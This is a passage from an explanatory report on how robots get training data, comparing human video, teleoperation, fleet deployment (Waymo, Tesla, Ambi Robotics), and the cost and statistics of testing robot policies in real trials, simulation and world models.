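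Zheng and colleagues (2026), at the chip maker NVIDIA, trained on tens of thousands of hours of egocentric (first-person) video and found that each doubling of the human data lowered the prediction error by about the same amount. Lin and colleagues point out that the method also needs a training stage in which people and robots do matching tasks, so a company can't rely on downloaded video alone.

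### How many human hours replace a robot hour?

At the example's prices, an hour of human recordings is a better purchase than an hour of robot data if it improves the policy at least 38% as much. Several experiments suggest that it can, at least when the recordings closely match the robot's task.

In EgoMimic, one of the studies in *Physical AI*, adding an hour of human recording helped more than adding an hour of robot data. Each hour of human recording contained about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 in an hour of teleoperation, so a human demonstration helped at least a tenth as much as a robot one. The human and robot data were unusually similar because the researchers built a robot that resembled a person and used the same cameras for both.

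*HumanEgo* (2026) varied the mix within a total of 30 minutes of data:

| Human data | Robot data | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 30 minutes | 65% |
| 7.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 72.5% |
| 22.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 0 minutes | 95% |

Its developers think the human data did better because the movements were smoother, covered more of the workspace and included almost no idle time. They advise anyone using their method not to buy any teleoperation. This may be good advice for a small project, but a result from half an hour of data is weak evidence about how to train a general-purpose robot.

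*EgoLoAF* (2026) compared human demonstrations with teleoperation as training data for a Unitree G1 humanoid, using equal numbers of video frames on four tasks, such as putting tissues in a cabinet and closing the door. The policy scored nearly the same with human demonstrations (73.1) as with teleoperation (74.4). However, the human-data policy also received information about where to touch each object, which the other policy didn't, so human frames alone may be somewhat less useful than robot frames.

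Fang and colleagues found that the effect of replacing teleoperation with human recordings depended heavily on the other training data. They gave each method eight hours to collect data for the bowl task and tested the policies in unfamiliar scenes. Replacing four hours of teleoperation (about 80 demonstrations) with four hours of human recording (400 demonstrations) lowered success by 5 percentage points, or one trial in 20, which could easily be chance. When both policies also had 400 simulated demonstrations, the same replacement raised success by 35 points.

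The likely explanation is that human recordings and simulation supply different things. The simulation contains movements the robot can make, from many starting positions, but its images look artificial. Human recordings show real tables, lighting and clutter. When Fang and colleagues removed the variety of backgrounds from the human recordings, the success rate with unfamiliar backgrounds fell from 80% to 20%. A company with no simulation and little robot data may therefore get much less from human video than the best results suggest.

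### Choosing which recordings to use

*SiMDex* tests whether a robot learns more from a small set of relevant recordings than from a random sample. Lin and colleagues divided EgoDex's 829 hours of recordings into 32 million overlapping samples of about one second. For each moment in their 12.4 hours of robot demonstrations, software searched for human samples with a similar instruction and similar starting finger positions. It then ranked those samples by how closely their wrist and finger movements matched the robot's over the next second. The final selection had 1.49 million samples, less than 5% of the total.

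They trained one policy on the robot data plus this selection, and another on the robot data plus an equal amount of randomly chosen human data. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Task | Random human data | Selected human data |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble and use a drill | 64.5% | 54.5% |
| Twist and flick a wheel | 24.5% | 47.2% |
| Pick and place four objects | 54.0% | 83.3% |
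| Average | 47.7% | 61.7% |

The average improvement is statistically significant, but the drop on the drill task isn't. When the search matched only the instruction and starting position, and not the movement, the average was 40.6%, no better than with random data.

Selecting recordings well seemed to help more than adding a lot of robot data. The policy trained on selected recordings scored about 58% with 6.2 hours of robot demonstrations, while the policy trained on random recordings scored 50.9% with 24.9 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of selection, because the extra robot data was of lower quality and the software had used all 12.4 hours of robot demonstrations to choose the recordings. There were also only five trials per task.

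### When more recordings stop helping

EgoDex contains no recordings of drilling, so the search found no useful examples of that stage, and the selected data did not improve performance on it. A larger collection would help with a gap like this only if it included the missing activity.

In a study of handheld grippers in *Physical AI*, robots kept performing better in new places as the researchers added more environments and objects to the training data, but extra demonstrations in familiar environments soon made little difference. Four people used this finding to plan an afternoon of recording, and the policies trained on those recordings succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks with new objects in new places.

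Fang and colleagues got the best results when human data made up about half of each training batch, alongside simulated data. At 90%, the policy did worse even in familiar scenes, probably because it learned human movements the robot couldn't copy. With a balanced mix, most of the remaining difference in reliability between familiar and unfamiliar scenes came from problems with coordinating the arms and timing contact, rather than with recognising objects. Fang and colleagues suggest giving the robot feedback from contact and adding reinforcement learning, which would bring the real robot back into training.

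## Learning from robots and vehicles already in use

Teleoperation and human recording cost money for every hour of data. When a robot does useful work, customers' payments can cover the cost of its data, which its sensors record anyway. Self-driving taxis already collect data this way on a large scale. But a robot has to be good at a job before anyone will pay for its work, and it usually needs data to become good.

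### When a robot pays for its own data

Suppose a robot costs $15 an hour to own and run, and does work worth $25 an hour. Each failure costs $5, which covers any damage and the time of the person who sorts it out. With r failures an hour, the net cost of running the robot is

15 + 5r − 25 = 5r − 10 dollars an hour

The robot breaks even at two failures an hour, so its data is free. At ten failures it loses $40 an hour, still much less than the $268 that a usable hour of teleoperation cost in the earlier example, so a developer with enough money might sensibly run a fleet at a loss. But the robot may learn less from an hour of its own attempts than from an hour of good demonstrations, and few customers want a robot that fails ten times an hour, even if it is free.

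The cost of a failure matters as much as the failure rate. If each failure cost $5,000 instead of $5, the same robot would have to average 500 hours between failures to break even. This is why a parcel-sorting robot can start work long before a driverless car can.

Most robots for household jobs are not ready to be put to work. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its model on tasks such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich, mostly with under nine hours of data per task. The policies succeeded 52% of the time on average, which is too low for a robot to earn much, though the company didn't try to make them as reliable as possible. A model without pretraining on robot data completed none of the tasks.

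### The deployment loop

Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as a project at Google, uses its cars' experience to improve their driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the process:

1. **Deploy:** the cars carry passengers and record what happens.
2. **Record failures:** a model called the Critic searches the recordings for poor driving.
3. **Correct:** software generates a better way to handle each situation.
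4. **Retrain:** the corrected examples become training data for the driving policy.
5. **Redeploy:** Waymo tests the new policy in simulation, where the Critic checks the fixes. If it passes a safety review, it goes into the cars.

A faster loop runs entirely in simulation, where the policy learns by reinforcement learning with the Critic's help.

The Critic is necessary because people couldn't watch all the footage. Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week in March. At 25 miles per hour, that is 160,000 hours of driving a week, enough to occupy 4,000 full-time reviewers.

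An automatic grader can miss problems. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". Waymo builds the driving policy, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model, so all three could share a blind spot. Rider complaints and crash reports are a useful check because they come from outside the system.

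### How far the cars have driven

Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009. By 2015 they had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, according to *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. Almost all such testing had a trained operator behind the wheel. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about 11 years after the project began.

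In February 2023, Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver. It had also driven tens of millions of miles on public roads over the previous decade. The driverless total reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and was growing by about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, the fleet drives a million miles in less than two days.

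Tesla collects data from its customers' cars, so it doesn't have to buy the cars itself. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers the car, but the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so Tesla doesn't have to pay a safety driver. The customers also pay for the software. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports 1.75 million active subscriptions, more than half of them monthly. If the monthly subscribers all paid the US price of $99 a month, they would bring in over $1 billion a year.

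Tesla released Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in 2015, but the company's count of driverless miles starts more than ten years later, on 22 January 2026. The count had reached 380,000 by late July and passed a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). By 18 October it was 3.1 million, according to *Robotaxi Tesla* (TecnoAndroid, 2026).

| | Waymo | Tesla |
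|---|---|---|
| First public driverless service | October 2020 | January 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 3.1 million (to 18 October 2026) |
| Recent pace per week | about 4 million | about 330,000 |
| Driverless vehicles registered in Texas, November 2026 | 1,297 | 1,302 |

The Texas figures come from Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), which notes that a registered vehicle isn't necessarily in service. Waymo's whole fleet is about 4,000 cars.

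Tesla's customers have driven much further with its supervised software than its robotaxis have driven. In Europe alone, more than 100,000 customers have covered over 160 million kilometres (100 million miles) with it. Yet Tesla started driverless service five years after Waymo, so a large supply of supervised miles isn't enough by itself. The comparison can't show how much the miles matter, because Waymo's cars use laser scanners, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras.

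Waymo argues that nothing can replace driverless miles. It has an interest in saying so, since it has nearly 90 times as many driverless miles as Tesla. But the claim is plausible, because when a human driver takes over, the recording can't show what the car would have done next or how other drivers would have reacted.

Data from driverless cars isn't completely free either. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Those miles produce data but no fares. Waymo also has to pay remote operators and depot staff.

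### What simulation contributed

Waymo had driven tens of billions of miles in simulation by early 2023, or very roughly a thousand for each real mile. It again reported "tens of billions" in an August 2026 post, probably as a running total. If that total is 20 billion, Waymo has now simulated about 74 miles for each real driverless mile.

Simply replaying a recorded drive isn't very useful for training. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded car behind it doesn't react and may drive straight through it. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which the other vehicles react.

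Waymo (2026) also introduced a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser-scanner data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the other vehicles. They can also replay a real event and test whether the car should have done something different. The model can create scenes that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

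The main benefit of simulation is probably that engineers can turn one rare event into thousands of practice attempts. It is a less reliable guide to how often an event happens or how people behave when it does. A realistic image of a flooded street doesn't show whether the driver ahead will stop, turn round or try to get through.

### Why rare events require so many miles

If an event happens once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars get a new training example of it about every two and a half weeks. At their recent pace, Tesla's driverless cars would get one about every seven months.

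Proving that the cars are safe can take even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far they would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013, US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F ≈ 275 million miles

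Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. A fleet that does so has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars are 20% safer than people, they will still kill someone occasionally, and it takes many more miles to distinguish 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09. The formula is

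n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' true rate. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The answer is 11.3 billion miles. For a 5% improvement, it is 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's fleet is now much larger, and the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims to expand its robotaxi fleet to 20,000 vehicles* (2026). At the current mileage per car, a fleet of that size would drive about a billion miles a year.

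| What the fleet has to show | Miles | 100 test cars | Waymo's current pace | 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than people's, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years | 3 months |
| 20% fewer deaths | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 57 years | 11 years |
| 20% fewer injuries | 161 million | 7.3 years | 10 months | 2 months |

Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough, or three years at Waymo's current pace. A fleet that safe would have an 87% chance of causing two deaths or fewer over that distance, compared with 5% for human drivers.

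Injuries are common enough to measure already. Waymo (2026) reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Tesla reports no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes. If both Tesla figures are right, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing no injuries. But at the national death rate, human drivers would have caused 0.03 deaths over that distance, so Tesla's record is almost no evidence about its rate of fatal crashes. Each company made its own comparison with human drivers.

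Learning from vehicles already in use makes their safety harder to prove, because every update changes the software that drives them. A hundred million safe miles with last year's software are only partial evidence that this year's is safe.

### Goldberg's case for conventional engineering

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks developers should make robots useful first and collect most of their data afterwards. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he recommends starting with a job in which the objects vary but the task and the place don't. Developers would use conventional engineering to make the robot reliable enough to sell, then use the data from its work to help it learn related jobs. The title refers to his estimate of how far robot data lags behind the data for language models.

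Goldberg uses "conventional engineering" to mean separate programs for problems such as planning a path or calculating joint angles. Engineers can test and repair each program separately, which is difficult with a single neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. He expects such networks to prevail eventually but doubts that investors will wait. In another 2025 talk, *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, he says that industry will adopt only robots with a real return on investment.

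His main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort parcels with suction cups. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg report in *PRIME-1* that Ambi had deployed over 80 machines and collected more than 200,000 hours of data by January 2025. Buying that many hours of teleoperation at $322 each would have cost about $64 million. The machines have sorted over 100 million parcels, or about one every seven seconds per machine.

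Each machine drops a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%. The company used simulation to train its first robots to grasp, so they needed little real data before they could start work.

Ambi later used some of the recordings to train a larger model, PRIME-1. The model first learned from 20 million images by reconstructing what one camera saw from another camera's view. Satish and colleagues then trained it on two tasks the machines already did. Its error in judging distances was 19% lower than the previous model's, and its error in predicting whether a grasp would work was 16% lower. These are prediction errors, so the number of dropped parcels may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage.

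Ambi had used only about 10% of its data for these tasks because of the cost of computing, so data was no longer the limiting factor for parcel sorting. The company has since started licensing its software for other makers' warehouse robots, and SiliconANGLE (2026) expects this to bring in more data.

This supports the first half of Goldberg's plan better than the second. Ambi has moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, but both jobs involve parcels in a warehouse and are very different from cooking dinner. When Satish and colleagues pretrained the distance model on public images instead of Ambi's own, its error was 23% higher. Data from one setting may be much less useful in another, though the amount of data could also have affected the result.

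### Practice and correction with π*0.6

Amin and colleagues used experience to train Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, the laundry-folding model from the first section, on a wider range of jobs, including making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. For espresso, the robot has 200 seconds to grind and tamp the coffee, lock the filter holder into the machine, brew a double shot and serve it. For boxes, it has ten minutes to fold a flat sheet into a box, label it and stack it.

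| Task | Effect of practice on successes per hour | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | about 50% more | over 90% |
| Varied laundry | more than doubled | under 90% |
| Espresso | more than doubled | over 90% |
| Boxes | about doubled | about 90% for folding and for labelling |

As with varied laundry, practice cut espresso failures by about half.

In the box task, each of the two practice rounds had 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator could take over. Training treated every correction as a good action. This teaches the robot to avoid or recover from large mistakes, but does little to make it faster, because taking over interrupts the work. Results got worse after the first round, then improved in the second.

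At ten minutes per attempt, the two rounds would take at most 320 robot-hours. That would cost about $21,000 at the earlier rate of $67 per paid hour, not counting resets. A factory that needs thousands of boxes could afford this.

Correcting a single recurring mistake can also take a lot of practice. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After 1,200 attempts, which took up to 67 hours, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The test used one orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table.

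The trained robots could work for long periods. One made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. But at a 90% success rate, one attempt in ten fails and someone has to deal with it. In paid work, people would not have to do some of the resets they did during training, because the next box arrives as part of the job, but the robot would still need a reliable way to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

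### Humanoids at work

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the π*0.6 method to a humanoid for shops, again with an operator on hand to correct it.

Humanoids could produce a lot of data if they did paid work. The 577 that Leju sold in 2025 would record over a million hours a year if each worked 2,000 hours, about six times what Ambi had collected by January 2025. But sales figures don't show how many robots have jobs or how much they do without help. A large fleet may depend on human teleoperators, as AgiBot's data-collection facility does, and then its data wouldn't be free. For humanoids, the best equivalent of driverless miles would be hours of paid work done without an operator.

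### When more deployment doesn't help

Factories already have thousands of robots, but Goldberg points out that most of them repeat the same movements, such as welding the same joint on every car. The thousandth hour of data recorded from such a robot contains almost nothing new. Companies also save little of this data.

Operators can also keep a fleet out of the situations they most need data on. Tesla's robotaxis mostly use low-speed routes and avoid motorways and more complicated parts of cities, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Austin accounts for 68% of their driverless miles, and less than 4% of the total was driven in rain. Starting with easy routes is sensible, but a good record on them doesn't show that the cars are ready for harder ones. Tesla now says customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of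 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones. Elon Musk had promised this by the end of 2025, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026).

Even a large, varied fleet can repeat its mistakes, since a clear record of a failure doesn't guarantee a quick fix. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. The regulator said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, with similar incidents on 18 May. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have driven almost 100 million miles between May and November.

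Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides everywhere it offered them. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, but it has itself argued that such miles can't fully replace driverless ones. A serious failure can therefore stop a company from collecting the data it needs to fix the problem.

Liability also limits how much a working robot can experiment. Reinforcement learning requires trying actions that might fail, which is acceptable when a robot is folding shirts and a mistake does little harm. A company can't let a car try risky turns on a public road, so the car has to practice them in simulation or on a closed track.

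In homes, privacy could be a bigger obstacle. A robot that folds laundry may film bedrooms, children and medicine bottles, and the developer needs footage of its failures to correct them. Some customers will refuse to share any. Processing video inside the robot would help, but if the robot uploads only a short description of each failure, the developer may not be able to work out what went wrong.

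## Slow testing and hardware redesign

A robotics team with plenty of training data can still progress slowly if finding out whether a change to the robot's policy helped takes days. Testing a coding model mostly takes computing time, but testing a robot usually requires someone to watch it and reset the scene after every attempt. Changing the robot itself takes even longer, because people have to design, order and assemble new parts.

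### Testing a coding model and a robot policy

To test a new coding model on 500 bugs, an engineer starts 500 containers, the model attempts one bug in each, and the projects' own tests score the results. If an attempt takes 20,000 tokens at 30 tokens per second, the model spends 11 minutes generating text. With enough GPUs to run all the attempts at once, the test could finish within an hour. At $5 per million tokens, it could cost about $50.

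Testing a robot policy usually goes like this:

1. An operator loads the policy, checks the cameras and lays out the objects.
2. The robot attempts the task while the operator watches, ready to stop it.
3. The operator judges by eye whether it succeeded.
4. The operator puts everything back, often in a new layout, and starts the next attempt.

Comparing OpenVLA, a robot foundation model, with its rivals took more than 2,500 attempts on four robot set-ups and over 100 hours of labour, according to *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025). That is about 2.4 minutes of labour per attempt. At that pace, 500 attempts take 20 hours and cost about $1,340, using the earlier figure of $67 per paid hour. A team may repeat such tests many times while developing a policy.

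The cost difference is smaller for long coding tasks. At the same rate, the 4.6-hour attempt in the earlier example costs $2.50, so 500 of them cost $1,250 and can still all finish on the same day. Twenty robots could also complete 500 short attempts in an hour, but their cameras, lighting and grippers would differ slightly, so each policy would have to run equally often on every robot.

### How many trials are enough?

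Suppose an old policy succeeds 80% of the time and a new one 90%. In 20 trials each, the team should expect 16 successes and 18, but luck could easily reverse the order. The number of trials each policy needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two success rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², for the same 95% confidence and 80% chance of detection as in the driving example. The 1.96 replaces the 1.645 because either policy might turn out to be better.

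| Success rates | Trials per policy | Trials in total | Hours at 2.4 minutes each | Hours at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 392 | 16 | 65 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,316 | 4,632 | 185 | 772 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 1,056 | 2,112 | 84 | 352 |

These times include resets. The formula is approximate when failures are very rare, and a common correction raises the 1,056 trials to about 1,270. Telling a 99% success rate from 99.9% takes fewer trials than telling 98% from 99%, because the better policy fails a tenth as often as the worse one instead of half as often.

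*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the reliability of commercial warehouse picking at over 99% and possibly 99.9%, based on interviews with roboticists. A robot that is 99% reliable needs help ten times as often as one that is 99.9% reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, which take about 120 hours at 2.4 minutes each.

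Many robot experiments, including several in earlier sections, use only 15 to 25 trials per policy. With 20 trials per policy, a team can reliably detect a difference in success rates only if it is as large as 30% versus 70%. A coding model needs just as many attempts for the same statistical confidence, but it can make them in parallel.

### The Toyota study

The Toyota Research Institute used much larger samples to test whether pretraining on many tasks helps a robot learn a particular one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), its researchers pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including 1,150 hours of public recordings from other robots. They then fine-tuned it on individual tasks and compared it with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

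They ran about 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. If the simulated trials had been run on real robots at 2.4 minutes each, they would have taken one operator nearly a year. Each policy got 50 real trials per task under each set of conditions, and usually 200 simulated ones. By the formula above, 50 trials can reliably separate success rates of 36% and 63%, while 200 can separate 43% and 57%.

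The operators didn't know which policy they were testing. They ran all the policies in random order from one starting layout, using a transparent image on a screen to put the objects back in the same places. Other staff checked about 27% of the trials, and in 2.3% of cases they disagreed about whether the robot had succeeded.

Pretraining helped overall. The fine-tuned model matched the single-task policies with three to five times less data for the new task. In simulation, it clearly outperformed them on 3 of 16 familiar tasks normally, and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed conditions such as lighting and textures. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model had no consistent advantage.

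Partial credit made the real trials more informative. The robot attempted five difficult new tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple. Success rates clearly separated the two methods on only two of them. When the researchers counted how many steps of each task the robot completed, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on four.

After the tests, the researchers found a coding error that had given the model some wrongly scaled data during pretraining. They didn't repeat the real-world trials because of the cost, whereas a software team would probably have rerun its tests. A smaller test in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under normal conditions but hurt the model in unfamiliar ones, so the published results may understate the benefit of pretraining. The researchers warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because many of the effects they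 found were measurable only with careful statistics and more trials than usual.

### Automatic resets

Zhou and colleagues removed the operator from most of the process. They trained one model to judge success from about 1,000 images and another to reset the scene from about 100 demonstrations. Setting up a new task took one to three hours of human work. The robot then ran about 500 trials a day and needed help three times.

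At that rate, the 392 trials needed to tell an 80% success rate from a 90% one take 19 hours, with almost no labour. *Physical AI* reports that one automated station made about 850 attempts a day at a drawer task, and that its scores agreed closely with those from tests run by people (r = 0.942). An r of 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

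Automatic resets work best when the robot can easily undo what it did. Closing a drawer it opened is easier than taking apart a half-made sandwich. Long tasks can fail at any step, so the system described in *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) plans each reset based on how the attempt ended. *ScaleEvals* (2026) avoids resets by letting robots keep playing with the same objects, with acrylic barriers to keep the objects within reach.

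### Shared test sites

Shared testing sites save each lab from building its own tests. *RoboChallenge* (2025) offers ten robots and 30 tasks over the internet, and users can keep their models on their own computers. *RoboDojo* also accepts remote submissions and standardises the lighting, the robots and the way staff reset each scene. Its 42 simulated tasks let developers find obvious problems before using a real robot. These sites still need staff, so they increase the number of tests without making each one much cheaper.

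Fixed tasks also show little about how a robot performs elsewhere. *RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks and compare two unnamed policies under the same conditions. It relied on volunteers, and according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often didn't finish the evaluations they had agreed to.

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead hired up to 30 full-time operators. In 41 days, the project ran 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, factories and food courts. That is about 139 a day, or fewer than five per operator if all 30 worked every day, though the operators also ran a separate set of fixed tasks.

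The extra work revealed a large gap between performance on fixed tasks and in varied settings. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, the best policy succeeded 84% of the time on five fixed tasks with a Franka arm. In the varied settings, without training for the particular task, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category, such as opening or stacking objects.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that they needed fewer comparisons if they chose pairs whose order was still uncertain. These pairs gave about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while random pairs took roughly 1,000.

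### Can a simulated test replace a real one?

Developers can use world models to test policies as well as to train them. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies in a video world model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the first images of real RoboArena tests. A vision-language model then scored each of the 4,186 videos from 0 to 5. It gave credit for progress made before a visual error, such as an object disappearing, so that the policy wasn't fully penalized for the world model's mistake.

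This took 100 GPU-hours, or $200 at $2 an hour. The same number of real trials at 2.4 minutes each would take 167 hours and cost about $11,200.

Other teams have made similar comparisons. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) covers 540 tests, but its world model receives each policy's sequence of actions, which is easier than having the policy react to generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026) compares 50 generated attempts per policy with 20 real ones. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *BWM* (2026) compare world models with physics simulators, so their results don't show how well the world models' scores match results on real robots.

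| Source | Scores compared with | Policies | Correlation, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Real robots | 8 | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | 6 | 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | Real robots | Various | 0.877 |
| *PrimeSim* | Physics simulator | 8 | 0.99 |
| *BWM*, six world models | Physics simulator | 5 | 0.483 to 0.986 |

A world model's scores can correlate highly with real results and still be wrong. If a model added 20 percentage points to every policy's real success rate, r would still be 1. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that show a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Models can also err in the other direction, as in PrimeSim's comparison, where an older type of model underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points.

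A mixture of good and bad policies is also easier to rank than two similar ones. PrimeSim ranked all eight of its policies correctly, but their success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, and individual scores were off by up to 7 points. Errors of that size could reverse the order of an 80% policy and an 85% one. Some world models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked two robot policies, Octo and OpenVLA, in the opposite order to real tests.

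Physics simulators can also give misleading results. Zhou and colleagues found that simulation errors affected some policies more than others, which changed how the policies ranked. In the Toyota study, policies turned a mug upright more often on real robots than in simulation, apparently because the simulator stopped them too soon. *PolaRiS* (2025) has users scan a real workspace, robot and objects to make the simulated test scene more realistic.

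For now, developers can sensibly use simulated tests to discard poor policies and save real trials for the best few, though comparing those few often takes the most trials.

### Redesigning the robot

Sometimes the problem is the robot's hand or arm. If a gripper can't detect that a plug is jammed, the team may need to add a touch sensor, which usually means changing the fingers, wiring and control software too.

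For example, a team might spend four weeks designing a new hand, six weeks waiting for motors and machined parts, two weeks on assembly, and two on calibration and first tests. That is 14 weeks per design, or fewer than four designs a year. A software team can give a coding agent a new tool and deploy the tool to every container the same day. A robotics team can speed up small changes by 3D-printing new fingers overnight, and it can build several designs at once. But it has to build a hand to find the design's flaws, unless its simulator is accurate enough to show them.

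Testing also wears out the hardware. Finger pads lose grip and cameras shift, so a policy tested on Friday may do worse than an equally good one tested on Monday. Testing policies in random order, as Toyota does, helps with this. Bad policies can also break things. For safety reasons, Nguyen and colleagues stopped one policy after a single attempt at a drawer task and another after nine attempts with a microwave.

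A redesign can also make existing data less useful, because the recordings show the previous hand. At $322 each, 500 usable hours of recordings cost a company $161,000. If each hour is worth half as much for the new hand, the redesign wastes about $80,000 of that, and the robot station in the earlier example would need six months to replace the lost value.

Toyota replaced the grippers and rearranged the wrist cameras on its robots, but it kept the old recordings and trained on data from both versions. This was possible partly because its policy outputs hand positions instead of joint angles, and because the training program can substitute blanks for missing camera images. Public recordings from other robots also improved results on new simulated tasks, except when the researchers had plenty of data for those tasks. Old data can therefore keep much of its value, at least when the new robot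 is similar. The simulator also needs updating, since two of Toyota's four simulated test scenarios still model the old hardware.

Test results may transfer between robots even less well than training data. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of policies on one robot only weakly predicted their ranking on another. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. One policy, GR00T N1.7, succeeded 82% of the time on the SO-101, a cheap arm, but only 42% on the Franka. Each robot had its own tasks, so the hardware may explain only part of the difference. A team that changes robots will probably still have to repeat many of its tests.

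### Laboratories as training environments

Some companies want to train AI systems on real experiments in chemistry, materials science and biology, where tests are also slow. According to Kourabi and Patel, a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and many take days. These are analysts' rough figures, but they put the cost far above that of software tests. At $500 each, 64 experiments cost $32,000, compared with $6.40 for 64 short coding attempts in the earlier example.

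A laboratory can run many samples at once, so the cost per result may fall a lot. The time is harder to reduce because adding robots does not make cells grow faster. If each round of experiments takes two days and the next depends on its results, 100 rounds take 200 days.

Periodic Labs, a start-up, is building a physical laboratory to train an AI scientist. Its models first test ideas in increasingly accurate simulators, and the company plans to save real experiments for the most promising ones. Medra plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and intends to supply data to AI developers. OpenAI has had GPT-5 propose changes to a laboratory procedure, receive the results and try again, with basic robotic systems carrying out the experiments.

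Kourabi and Patel note that people have worked on laboratory automation for decades. They expect improvement to come from limiting what each laboratory does rather than from a sudden breakthrough. A laboratory that runs only one type of experiment could produce results quickly and reliably, but an AI system trained on those results might learn little about other types.

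## Whether lack of data is what holds robots back

Robots have far less training data than language models, and in most experiments more data improves their performance. The best-known estimate of the shortage is in years of data, but the variety of places and objects in the data probably matters more. Learning methods that need far more practice than people do, hands with little sense of touch, and limited budgets could also be holding robots back.

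### The 100,000-year estimate

Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data and took just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take 100,000 years.

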